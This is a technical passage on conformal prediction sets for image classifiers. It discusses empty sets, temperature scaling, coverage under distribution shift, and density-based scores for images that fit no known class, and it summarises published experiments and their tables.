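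These empty sets keep coverage from rising above the target. Suppose a classifier always predicts the correct label with certainty. Including that label in every set would give 100% coverage, so to get exactly 90% for each image, the ideal version of APS must return an empty set 10% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues point this out and take it as a reason not to aim for exact coverage on every individual image when the labels are nearly certain.

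In practice APS returned fewer empty sets than that. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that 11,627 of 20,000 ImageNet photographs had an APS set with one label or none, and that 88% of these sets contained the true label. An empty set can't contain the true label, so only the other 12% could have been empty, which is at most about 7% of all the photographs.

Huang and colleagues analysed an extreme case in which the score uses only the label's rank and u. If the network's accuracy is at least 1 − α, every set has either one label or none, depending only on u. With an accuracy of 95% and α = 0.1, the chance of an empty set is 1 − 0.90/0.95, or 5.3%, for every image. If accuracy is below 1 − α, no set is empty.

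RAPS behaves similarly when the penalty is large. With λ = 1 and k_reg = 1, any calibration photograph that the network mislabels has a score above 1. If accuracy is below the target, q̂ is also above 1, so the top label, whose score can't exceed 1, always enters the set. A ResNet-152 with these settings and a 90% target would never return an empty set.

### Implementations that forbid empty sets

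Some versions of APS and RAPS never produce empty sets. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for APS that adds labels until their total probability reaches q̂, and includes the label that takes it there. They adjusted the formula to avoid empty sets, but the change also adds a label to most other sets. At q̂ = 0.90, the first sprite now gets {jellyfish} and the second gets all three labels. Extra labels cannot lower coverage, so the guarantee still holds.

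The Python code printed beside that formula instead keeps only the labels whose running total is at most q̂, so it can return an empty set. Two people who follow the same page of the tutorial could therefore get different results for the same sprite, {jellyfish} from the formula and an empty set from the code.

RAPS also first includes the label that crosses the threshold, then may remove it depending on the random number. Users can turn off the randomisation with a single flag, and every set then has at least one label. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that randomisation has little practical importance because it changes a set by at most one label. That is reasonable for a set of 20 labels, but removing the only label from a one-label set leaves it empty, which changes its meaning.

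The papers also contain two errors that affect code written from them. The algorithms of Romano and colleagues and of Angelopoulos and colleagues both use the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th largest calibration score as the threshold, but the proof requires the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest. The pseudo-code for RAPS sets also reverses the comparison with the random number. For an image with an MSP of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.95, code that followed it literally would return an empty set about 96% of the time instead of 4%.

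Running a program many times on an image with an MSP of 0.999, with the threshold fixed at 0.95, shows which version it uses. A version that never returns an empty set will always return one label, the plain score rule will always return an empty set, and the randomised version will return an empty set about 5% of the time.

### Temperature and set size

Many users apply temperature scaling before conformal prediction and compute q̂ from the rescaled softmax outputs. In Dabah and Tirer's experiments, every fitted temperature was above 1, which lowers confidence. The table gives the average number of labels in their prediction sets at α = 0.1, before and after scaling.

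| Data and network | T | LAC | APS | RAPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.227 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.524 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.761 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |

Temperature scaling hardly changes LAC's prediction sets, because the cut-off moves with the softmax outputs. With two classes it can't change them at all, because each label's output depends only on the difference between the two logits, and dividing every difference by the temperature T preserves the order of the scores. With more classes, temperature can change which images have the highest MSP, so a particular sprite may still gain or lose a label.

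APS and RAPS sets grow for many images, not just a few extreme ones. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the photographs got a larger set, about half got one of the same size, and a small minority got a smaller one. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Temperature Scaling for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, found the same growth with several other calibration methods. Lowering the temperature shrank the sets. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the average APS set fell from 20 labels at a temperature of 1.3 to 5 labels at 0.5. At temperatures of 0.2 and below, the sets of a ResNet-18 became large again because the computer rounded the smallest softmax outputs to zero.

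Dabah and Tirer prove that a higher temperature lowers the APS threshold, which by itself would make the sets smaller. But a higher temperature also lowers the running totals of softmax outputs, and they argue that these totals fall more for typical photographs than for the hard ones that determine the threshold.

Raising the temperature can remove an empty set, as in this invented example. Suppose a hard calibration photograph has outputs of (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) and its true label ranks second. Its APS score without randomisation is 0.95, and suppose this score sets the threshold, q̂. A clear photograph with outputs of (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) then gets an empty set, because 0.97 is above q̂. At T = 2 the hard photograph's score falls to 0.86, and q̂ falls with it if that photograph still sets the threshold. The clear photograph's MSP falls further, to 0.80, which is below the new q̂, so its set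 now contains one label.

Dabah and Tirer also claim to prove that temperature can affect coverage only through photographs that the network mislabels. Their proof assumes that the set always contains the true label when the network's first choice is right. This assumption fails when a photograph that the network classifies correctly gets an empty set, which happened with LAC for at least 3.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

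A higher temperature does make coverage more even across classes for APS and RAPS. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the average gap between actual and target coverage in the worst 5% of classes fell from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points with APS. Dabah and Tirer therefore suggest using two temperatures, one for the confidence shown to the user and another for the prediction sets. The second temperature also affects how often the sets are empty, and that rate can't be inferred from an average size above 1.

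## What prediction sets do on shifted and unrelated images

Researchers test how prediction sets behave when the exchangeability assumption fails by fixing the threshold on familiar photographs and applying it unchanged to other images. If those images show known classes, researchers can measure coverage; otherwise, they can measure only the sizes of the sets.

### Known classes in altered images

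In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) used half of the ImageNet validation photographs to set thresholds for 90% coverage, then formed prediction sets for the other half and for four collections of shifted images. They tested a smaller and a larger network from each of three families: ResNets, which are convolutional; ViT transformers, pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet; and DeiT transformers, trained only on the standard 1,000 classes.

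The mildest shift is ImageNet-V2, 10,000 new photographs whose collectors followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Kasa and Taylor used four of ImageNet-C's corruptions at five levels of severity. ImageNet-A, a companion to ImageNet-O, contains photographs of known classes that people recognise but a ResNet-50 gets wrong. ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of known classes.

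The table gives coverage and the mean number of labels per set for two of the six networks. The ImageNet-C figures are averages over the five severity levels.

| Test images | ResNet-50, LAC | ResNet-50, APS | ViT-B, LAC | ViT-B, APS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | 89.9%, 2.05 | 89.9%, 9.06 | 90.0%, 1.19 | 90.0%, 4.64 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 80.9%, 2.46 | 86.3%, 15.80 | 80.5%, 1.22 | 87.7%, 9.10 |
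| ImageNet-C, brightness | 82.7%, 2.52 | 90.2%, 28.38 | 85.6%, 1.22 | 89.9%, 8.26 |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 52.8%, 3.10 | 86.4%, 117.77 | 71.8%, 1.16 | 89.4%, 27.10 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 48.5%, 2.94 | 81.5%, 114.90 | 72.8%, 1.16 | 91.2%, 34.06 |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 51.2%, 2.66 | 87.8%, 177.81 | 68.2%, 1.04 | 91.3%, 82.53 |
| ImageNet-R | 50.4%, 3.37 | 71.0%, 26.55 | 58.1%, 0.95 | 83.6%, 27.47 |
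| ImageNet-A | 2.9%, 3.08 | 20.3%, 16.13 | 48.6%, 1.20 | 80.3%, 16.39 |

LAC's coverage was about nine percentage points below its target even on ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet-A, its sets for ResNet-50 averaged about three labels and missed the correct one 97% of the time, partly because the dataset was selected from images that a ResNet-50 mislabels. APS kept much more of its coverage by returning long lists of labels. On low-contrast images with the larger DeiT network, its sets averaged 216 labels and included the correct one 98.4% of the time, well above the target.

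Kasa and Taylor conclude that sets grow under distribution shift, and they treat this growth as a sign that the network is uncertain. With LAC, this holds for ResNet-50 but not for ViT-B. ViT-B's sets averaged 1.19 labels on ordinary photographs and between 0.95 and 1.22 on the shifted images, while coverage fell to as little as 48.6%. Users could not have detected this drop from set size alone.

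Even small changes to an image can lower coverage. When Kasa and Taylor tested photographs with a translucent watermark, LAC's coverage was 65.7% with ResNet-50 and 85.5% with ViT-B.

A fourth method, conformal training, changes the network itself. It splits each training batch in two, sets a threshold on one half, forms prediction sets for the other half and adjusts the weights to make those sets smaller. Among the shifted collections, it was tested only on ImageNet-V2, with a ResNet-50 and a 99% target. Training for smaller sets on familiar photographs also reduced the average set on ImageNet-V2 from 50.79 to 46.99 labels, but it didn't make the network more robust, as coverage was 97% with or without it.

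### Drawings, cartoons and video-game images

ImageNet-R is the closest thing to a measured test on sprites. It contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including some from video games. Each image has a correct label, like the beagle sprite and unlike the invented creature. Kasa and Taylor report averages over the whole collection, so results for the game images could differ. In the next table, the arrows run from the mean set size on ImageNet photographs to the mean on ImageNet-R.

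| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | LAC coverage | LAC set size | RAPS coverage | RAPS set size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 50.4% | 2.05 → 3.37 | 48.9% | 3.78 → 3.49 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.3% | 53.4% | 1.79 → 2.74 | 52.8% | 2.98 → 3.14 |
| DeiT-S | 46.0% | 50.8% | 1.42 → 1.39 | 58.8% | 2.09 → 5.25 |
| DeiT-B | 53.4% | 55.4% | 1.24 → 1.01 | 62.6% | 1.59 → 3.66 |
| ViT-S | 46.1% | 51.6% | 1.37 → 1.32 | 59.2% | 1.72 → 3.59 |
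| ViT-B | 56.8% | 58.1% | 1.19 → 0.95 | 67.9% | 1.54 → 3.20 |

The LAC sets grew for both ResNets and shrank for all four transformers, probably because of how high each network's cut-off was. An image with a flat softmax output gets several labels if the cut-off is low and none if it is high. More accurate networks can meet the coverage target with a higher cut-off, so the flatter outputs that cartoons tend to produce are more likely to remove labels from their sets than to add any.

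ViT-B's sets on ImageNet-R contained 0.95 labels on average, so at least 5% of them were empty. The network labelled 56.84% of the images correctly, but 58.1% of the sets contained the true label, so at least 1.3% of the sets contained both the true label and a wrong first choice. Because those sets had two or more labels, the minimum share of empty sets rises to about 6%. At most 42% were empty, since the other 58% contained the true label. Every image shows a class the network knows, so it would be a mistake to read an empty set as a sign that the image belongs to no known class.

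RAPS sets stay small because the method penalizes low-ranked labels. For the transformers, Kasa and Taylor added 0.1 to the score for every rank beyond the second, so a label ranked tenth has a penalty of 0.8 and rarely enters the set. A stronger penalty can cap the set size. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that RAPS with a penalty of 1 for every rank beyond the fifth never returned more than five labels on ImageNet. APS has no such limit. On ImageNet-R, its sets averaged 23 to 74 labels, and its coverage was between 71.0% and 85.1%.

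With ResNet-50, the average RAPS set shrank from 3.78 labels on ordinary photographs to 2.25 on ImageNet-V2, even though the LAC and APS sets grew on the same images. This is hard to explain, but the RAPS settings may have differed between the two tests, so the RAPS figures for the ResNets should be read with some caution.

### Later tests and recalibration

In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison of LAC, APS and RAPS on 17 large pretrained models, including DINOv2 and CLIP. They also found that APS kept the most coverage on shifted versions of ImageNet but produced larger sets, and that transformer models lost less coverage than convolutional ones.

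They go further than Kasa and Taylor in recommending APS, arguing that it does not violate the coverage guarantee in several difficult but realistic settings. On shifted images, though, good coverage is only an empirical result for particular models and test sets. In the earlier experiment, APS missed its coverage target on ImageNet-R with all six networks.

The direct remedy is to calibrate on the new kind of image. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this for ImageNet-V2, using 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing, and RAPS reached its target coverage again even though the networks had been trained on the original ImageNet. Someone with a few hundred labelled sprites of beagles, violins and other known classes could do the same. Images of the invented creature can't be used for calibration because they have no true label to score.

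Labelled images of the new kind are often unavailable. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) starts with a threshold from 25,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, as in Kasa and Taylor's experiment, and makes all later adjustments using unlabelled images. But changing the threshold only trades coverage against set size, at a rate that the score and the network determine. As *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, two methods with the same score produce identical sets whenever their thresholds are equal. The paper's own method reached a 90% target with a ResNet-50 on shifted ImageNet images, but with very large sets.

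### Images of unrelated scenes

Akhavan Attar and colleagues tested semantic shift by calibrating a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and then forming prediction sets for images from Places365, a collection of scene photographs. They compared the sizes of these sets but didn't report their coverage, which they regard as meaningless in this setting. The table gives the mean number of labels per set, out of a possible 100. The last two columns are for their energy-weighted version of each score, which the next part explains.

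| Score and α | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | CIFAR-100, energy-weighted | Places365, energy-weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APS, 0.1 | 3.17 | 6.18 | 3.16 | 86.76 |
| RAPS, 0.1 | 3.13 | 3.70 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| SAPS, 0.1 | 2.87 | 3.78 | 2.87 | 5.55 |
| APS, 0.05 | 6.91 | 14.91 | 6.49 | 93.40 |
| RAPS, 0.05 | 8.17 | 8.95 | 6.18 | 9.05 |
| SAPS, 0.05 | 7.47 | 8.82 | 5.94 | 9.53 |

Without the weighting, the change of subject had little effect on RAPS. At α = 0.1, its average set size grew from 3.13 to 3.70 labels, too small a difference to notice in a single set. This is again partly because of the penalty, which in this experiment was 0.2 for every rank beyond the second, twice as strong as the one Kasa and Taylor used for transformers. APS sets roughly doubled in size, but an ordinary difficult photograph can also produce a set of six labels out of 100.

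Some of the unrelated images from Places365 also show things that CIFAR-100 has classes for, including bridges, castles, houses, skyscrapers, mountains and the sea. For a photograph of a castle, the set {castle} would be correct, and a larger set would be unnecessary. This overlap could make the sets grow less than they would on images that belong to none of the classes.

### What a mean size can hide

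Akhavan Attar and colleagues set out what a reliable method should do with an unfamiliar image. It should return either an empty set or a larger one than usual, and it should rarely return a set with only one or two labels, because that would suggest a confident identification. A mean size can't show whether a method meets this standard. Each of these made-up batches of ten images has a mean of 3.7 labels:

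| Sizes of the ten sets | Mean |
| --- | --- |
| seven sets of 4, three sets of 3 | 3.7 |
| nine sets of 1, one set of 28 | 3.7 |
| eight empty sets, one of 18, one of 19 | 3.7 |

The second batch is the failure that the standard is meant to exclude, and the third is close to what someone looking for empty sets would want. The RAPS penalty makes a set of 28 labels unlikely, but APS has no such penalty. With 100 classes, the ordinary APS mean of 6.18 would be possible even if 95% of the Places365 images had one-label sets and the rest had sets of all 100 labels.

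For Places365, Akhavan Attar and colleagues report only these means and a histogram of SAPS set sizes at α = 0.05. They don't give the share of images with an empty set or a one-label set, even though their own standard refers to both. Their results therefore don't show how often a user would see {castle} for a picture of something that isn't on the list of labels.

### Energy weighting

The weighting multiplies an ordinary nonconformity score by a number that depends on the image's free energy F(x):

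S_energy(x, y) = S(x, y) × G(x), where G(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(−βF(x)))

Akhavan Attar and colleagues set β to 1. For nearly all their images, −F(x) was well above 0, which makes G(x) almost equal to −F(x). A negative weight would reverse the order of the scores, so the logarithm keeps G(x) positive in the rare cases where −F(x) is not. The method computes scores the same way for calibration photographs and new images, so the coverage guarantee for familiar images still holds.

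A label enters the set if S(x, y) × G(x) ≤ q̂, which is the same as

S(x, y) ≤ q̂ / G(x)

The weighting therefore gives each image its own threshold on the original score. The two CIFAR-100 images discussed earlier had nearly equal confidence but negative free energies of 32.49 and 14.08. If q̂ were 20, their thresholds would be 0.62 and 1.42. APS scores can't exceed 1, so the second image's prediction set would contain all 100 labels.

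With the same thresholds, RAPS sets would grow much less. The second image's confidence was 0.998, so every label after the first has an APS score close to 1. The RAPS penalty raises this to about 1.4 for the fourth label and 1.6 for the fifth, so the set stops at four labels. This probably explains why the weighting raised the average set size on Places365 to 86.76 labels for APS but only to 5.53 for RAPS.

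An energy-weighted APS set always contains every label when G(x) is at or below q̂. In effect, the method is a free-energy detector that signals an unfamiliar image by listing every class. The published mean set sizes put limits on how well it works. Suppose a user flags every image whose set has at least 50 labels. At α = 0.1, sets on CIFAR-100 average 3.16 labels, so the rule flags at most 6.3% of the familiar photographs, because a larger share would raise the average above 3.16. Sets on Places365 average 86.76 labels, so it flags at least 74% of the scenes. This is a good result, but it comes from one network and one pair of datasets. No similar limits are available for RAPS and SAPS, whose averages on Places365 stay below ten labels.

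The weighting makes empty sets less likely on unfamiliar images, because a small G(x) raises the threshold that the top label's score must exceed for the set to be empty. If the network gives the invented creature a high free energy, the user will see a longer list of wrong labels. Akhavan Attar and colleagues consider this an honest signal of uncertainty for systems that have no separate detector. But the user has to know that a list of 90 labels means the image is unfamiliar. With RAPS, a list of five or six labels could just as easily come from a blurry photograph of a known class.

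### People labelling images with the help of prediction sets

Whether a long list is useful depends on what people do with it. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested this in an online experiment with 600 participants. Each participant labelled 16 ImageNet images and saw one of four displays:

- no predictions at all
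- the network's first choice, with its softmax output
- its ten most probable labels, with their softmax outputs
- a RAPS prediction set, calibrated for 95% coverage

The network was a wide ResNet with 101 layers. It labelled 82.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and the true label was among its top ten labels for 97.9%. Participants could choose any label, including those not displayed.

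The images came from a pool of 40 ordinary photographs and 40 corrupted ones, which the experimenters called out-of-distribution. They tried 15 kinds of corruption and kept the five that hurt the network's accuracy most, which were snow, frost and three kinds of blur, all at the highest severity. Each participant saw four ordinary images and 12 corrupted ones. Within each type of image, the experimenters balanced easy images against hard ones and smaller prediction sets against larger ones.

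On ordinary photographs, participants who saw prediction sets were less accurate than those who saw the most probable labels, but on corrupted images they were more accurate, especially when the sets were small. Participants didn't seem to notice this benefit. When asked how much of a possible $8 in earnings they would pay to keep their display, they offered about the same amount for every kind of display, and if anything slightly less for prediction sets. They also tended to rely too much on predictions, even poorly calibrated ones.

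Zhang and colleagues report that RAPS kept good coverage on the corrupted images, which seems to conflict with Kasa and Taylor's results. The two studies probably differ because the sets could grow larger in Zhang and colleagues' labelling experiment, where 1,179 of 25,000 sets had more than 100 labels even on ordinary photographs. Kasa and Taylor's RAPS sets for corrupted images averaged fewer than five labels. The target coverage was also higher in the labelling experiment, at 95% instead of 90%.

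Empty sets are rare in this experiment. The report on ordinary photographs groups sets with no label and sets with one label together. Of these 13,967 sets, 96.1% contained the true label, so at most 3.9% could have been empty, or about 2% of all the photographs.

A snow-covered or blurred image of a beagle still has a correct label. These corrupted images test covariate shift, and a prediction set can help with them because it may contain the correct label. For the invented creature, every label in the set is wrong, and a larger set gives people more wrong labels to choose from. An experimenter would have to include images with no correct label and let participants answer "none of these" to find out whether people would reject the whole set.

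## Scores built to give an empty set on unfamiliar images

LAC, APS, RAPS and SAPS all start from softmax outputs, which compare the classes with one another. A score can instead measure how well an image fits each class on its own. An image that fits no class then gets an empty set, even if one class fits far better than the rest. Hechtlinger and colleagues do this with an estimate of p(x|y), the density of image x among images of class y:

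C(x) = {y : p̂(x|y) ≥ t_y}

Each class has its own threshold t_y, which comes from that class's own images.

In the earlier example of a perfect classifier, the typical photograph had a density of 10⁻³ among jellyfish and 10⁻⁶ among beagles, the sprite had 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³³, and the classifier gave both images a probability of 0.999 for "jellyfish". If both classes have a density threshold of 10⁻⁴, the photograph gets {jellyfish} and the sprite gets an empty set. An image with a density of 10⁻³ in both classes would get both labels, so ambiguous and unfamiliar images now get different sets.

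### One density and one threshold per class

The method treats every class separately.

1. Split the labelled images of class y into two parts.
2. Estimate the density p̂(x|y) from the first part.
3. Compute this density for each image in the second part, and set t_y so that a share 1 − α of them reach it.
4. For a new image, include every class whose estimated density at that image reaches its threshold.

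With the usual small correction for a finite number of calibration images, coverage is at least 1 − α for each class, which is a stronger guarantee than average coverage over all classes. Each class needs its own calibration images, at least 99 for α = 0.01. The share of familiar images with an empty set is still at most α.

Estimating a density over raw pixels would be hopeless, so Hechtlinger and colleagues removed the last layer of Xception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and used its 2,048 features. For each of the 1,000 classes they fitted a kernel density estimate. This places a small bump at the features of every training image in the class and averages the bumps. With the common Gaussian bump it is

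p̂(x|y) ∝ average over i of exp(−‖h(x) − h(x_i)‖² / 2b²)

where h(x) is the feature vector of x, the x_i are the training images of class y, and b sets the width of the bumps. The estimate is high where many training images lie nearby.

Density estimation in 2,048 dimensions is unreliable, but the method uses only the order in which p̂ ranks images within a class, because each threshold is a quantile. The estimates were also very informative about the classes, since choosing the class with the highest density gave the right label for 72.1% of the validation photographs, compared with 79% for Xception. A user can add or remove a class without changing the others.

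### Noise, Pollock paintings and a boxing match

Hechtlinger and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of picture that fit no ImageNet class. For comparison, they ran Inception-v4, an ordinary classifier, on the same pictures.

| Pictures | α | Empty sets | Inception-v4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 0.01 | 100 of 100 | top label averaged 0.0836 |
| Paintings by Jackson Pollock | 0.5 | 11 of 11 | a label above 0.5 for 7 of 11 |
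| Photograph of a boxing match | 0.55 | 1 of 1 | "volleyball" at 0.38 |

The noise test used the most lenient thresholds, since at α = 0.01 each class accepts 99% of its own images. The result is clear, but the test was easy because Inception-v4's confidence on the noise images was so low that a LAC set with a cut-off of 0.12 would probably have been empty for most of them too.

The paintings are more interesting because the ordinary classifier was often confident about them, with labels such as "coil", "ant" and "spider web". But there were only 11. If they were a random sample of a larger collection, getting empty sets for all 11 would only show with 95% confidence that at least 76% of the collection gets an empty set. The thresholds were also much stricter than in the noise test. At α = 0.5, each class rejects half of its own images.

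The boxing photograph is the weakest evidence of the three. Its set was empty for α as low as 0.55, which implies that some class accepted it at slightly lower values. The photograph therefore had a higher density for that class than more than half of the class's own photographs. At α = 0.1, the level used in most of the experiments described so far, it would have received at least one label.

The tests use different values of α, so they don't show how the method would perform at any single setting. The comparison also changes both the type of score and the network, since the densities use Xception's features and the confidences come from Inception-v4.

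### The price on ordinary photographs

At α = 0.5, the sets for ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 2.7 labels, and 25.2% were empty. The paintings got empty sets far more often, so the score does respond to something unusual about them. But a user who accepted this setting would get no labels for about a quarter of familiar photographs.

About a third of the non-empty sets also miss the true label. At this α, half of all sets miss it, and 25.2% of all sets are empty, so about 24.8% contain only wrong labels. For comparison, LAC with a ResNet-152 reached 90% coverage with an average of only 1.95 labels per set.

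Hechtlinger and colleagues also show the sets at α = 0.7 for the first 20 validation photographs, which they used to avoid picking favourable examples. Nine sets are empty, nine contain the right label and two contain only a wrong one ("ski" for an alp and "sleeping bag" for a cradle). The set for a Shetland sheepdog contains the right breed, another breed and "toilet".

Separate thresholds can also remove the correct label before a wrong one. For a photograph of a brain coral, the set at α = 0.8 was {brain coral, coral reef}. At α = 0.9 it contained only "coral reef", because that class had a lower threshold. At α = 0.95 the set was empty.

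The long sets result from judging each class separately. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *MMDCP* that density-based sets are often worse at classification because they ignore comparisons between classes. Guan and Tibshirani illustrate the problem in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (2019) with two classes in ten dimensions that differ only in the first. Suppose the class means are three standard deviations apart in that dimension, and each class accepts the 95% of its own points closest to its mean. A class would also accept about 15% of the other class's points if distance were measured in the first dimension alone, but about half of them if it were measured in all ten, because random variation in the other nine raises the distance threshold. A network's features may contain hundreds of dimensions that don't help distinguish a given pair of classes.

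Hechtlinger and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the other classes' densities, p̂(x|y) − λ Σ p̂(x|y′), which removes a class from regions where other classes are common. On a small dataset of iris measurements, the resulting boundaries between classes were much like an ordinary classifier's, and most of the space still had no label. They didn't report results for this score on ImageNet.

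### Familiar classes that look different

An empty set from a density score means that the image's features are unusual for every class, which can happen even when one of the known labels is correct. In one experiment, a small network trained to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, was right for 96.3% of new CelebA images but only 57.7% of faces from IMDB-Wiki, where poses and framing vary more. This is covariate shift, because the faces in both collections belong to the same two classes. On CelebA, almost every error of the density method was an empty set. On IMDB-Wiki, strict thresholds left many faces without a label, and lenient ones gave many faces both labels.

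Adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to mislead a classifier, can also get empty sets. Hechtlinger and colleagues altered 200 photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly, targeting a particular wrong label for each. With one such attack and α = 0.5, most of the sets were empty, none contained the true label, and 1.5% contained the attacker's label. An empty set is safer than a confident wrong label, but a person would still recognise the object. The beagle sprite could easily get an empty set because of its drawing style, just like the invented creature.

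### Distances as nonconformity scores

Evaluating 1,000 kernel density estimates for each picture is slow, and a distance to each class is a simpler alternative. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the class mean, relative to how much the class varies in that direction:

d(x, y) = √((h(x) − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_y))

where μ_y is the mean feature vector of class y and Σ_y is its covariance matrix. If the features are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each feature's deviation by its standard deviation before adding up the squares. A nearest-neighbour score is simpler still, since it is the distance from h(x) to the closest training image of the class.

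Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, used both distances to build prediction sets with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They calibrated the sets on 2,000 images and tested them on 8,000. The table gives the mean number of labels per set with the LAC procedure. Gram, a third detection score, measures unusual correlations between a network's activations.

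| Score | α = 0.005 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 2.44 | 1.73 | 1.03 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.85 | 1.47 | 1.04 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.57 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Gram | 9.57 | 8.34 | 1.89 |

The Mahalanobis score gave the smallest sets at the two strictest levels, though Novello and colleagues do not claim that it is better in general. The experiment contains no unfamiliar images, and its scores would be poorly suited to them. Before calibration, Novello and colleagues passed the distances through a softmax across the ten classes, which keeps only the differences between distances. Suppose one image lies at distances of 5, 9 and 10 from three classes, and another at 105, 109 and 110. If closer classes get larger outputs, the nearest class gets 0.976 in both cases. The two images therefore get the same prediction set, even though the second is far from every class.

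A score meant to produce empty sets has to keep the actual distance from each class. Lin and colleagues use a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features. They set a threshold for each class and call a point with an empty set an outlier. In a simulation with four classes and 1,000 features, the method caught every outlier and covered 95.0% of the familiar points. But the simulated outliers came from a distribution with 3.5 times the variance, so almost all of them were far from every class. The other tests use wheat-seed measurements and industrial control charts, and none uses images.

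Novello and colleagues also compared how well the distances detect unfamiliar images, using a ResNet-18 on the OpenOOD test sets. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training data and test group | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 87.68% | 86.72% | 90.70% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 91.00% | 90.20% | 93.10% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.42% | 58.79% | 80.25% |
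| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.58% | 70.06% | 82.32% |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.30% | 62.51% | 81.75% |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 90.20% | 74.94% | 93.47% |

The nearest-neighbour distance beat MSP on all three far-OOD groups, which is encouraging for sprites. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP everywhere, and much worse when there were more classes. Yet it produced the smallest sets on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.005, so small sets on familiar images are not evidence that a score can detect unfamiliar ones.

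### An evidential score

Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues, in *An Uncertainty Quantification Method Based on Evidence theory and Conformal Prediction*, keep LAC's rule and change the probabilities that go into it. Their network turns each logit into an amount of evidence, e_k = exp(z_k), after limiting very large and very small logits. The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. Its mean is

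p̂_k = (e_k + 1) / (K + e_1 + … + e_K)

and the nonconformity score is 1 − p̂_k. Without the added 1s and the K this would be the ordinary softmax. With them, the overall level of the logits matters. Take ten classes, one with a logit of 5 and nine with a logit of 0. The softmax gives the first class 0.943 and the evidential formula gives 0.892. If every logit falls by 5, the softmax output stays at 0.943 but the evidential probability drops to 0.181. An image with little evidence for any class can therefore fall below the cut-off even though one class is clearly ahead.

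Hoblos and colleagues trained a LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST digits and calibrated at α = 0.01. The sets were empty for only 0.23% of ordinary test digits, 27.83% of digits under heavy noise and 23.76% of pictures from Fashion-MNIST, which shows clothing. Empty sets were thus far more common on unfamiliar images, but 69.39% of the clothing pictures still got exactly one digit, which looks like a confident identification. On the noisy digits, the sets contained the true digit only 10.48% of the time, so at least 61% of those sets were non-empty and wrong.

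Hoblos and colleagues didn't run LAC with an ordinary softmax on the same LeNet, so their experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from the evidence. Their results for a second network, which include a more impressive-looking average of 0.31 labels on clothing, can't all be correct. They give 88.58% coverage on test digits with an average of 0.79 labels per set, but the share of sets that contain the true label can't exceed the average number of labels per set.

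The evidential score also has a problem with flat outputs, similar to LAC's. With no evidence at all, every class gets a probability of 1/K, so the set is either empty or full, depending on the cut-off. When Hoblos and colleagues trained a two-class model on records of Titanic passengers and gave it data about forest fires, about 73% of the sets contained both labels and almost none were empty.

### When a sprite lands near a known class

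Density and distance scores can't flag an unfamiliar image whose features match those of a known class, like the handwritten digits that a clothing classifier took for ankle boots. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and showed it dogs. The network didn't need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs to tell cats from vehicles, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting the dogs, barely better than guessing.

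To see how much of this remains in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of unfamiliar ones. They gave it labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a test set of objects from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible for any method that uses the features, which is a little too strong because a curved boundary might separate images that a linear one can't. Still, no ordinary detector they tried did as well as the linear classifier.

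Much of the remaining gap came from features that don't help with the task. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar images, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals, so a user would have to know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect before choosing the directions.

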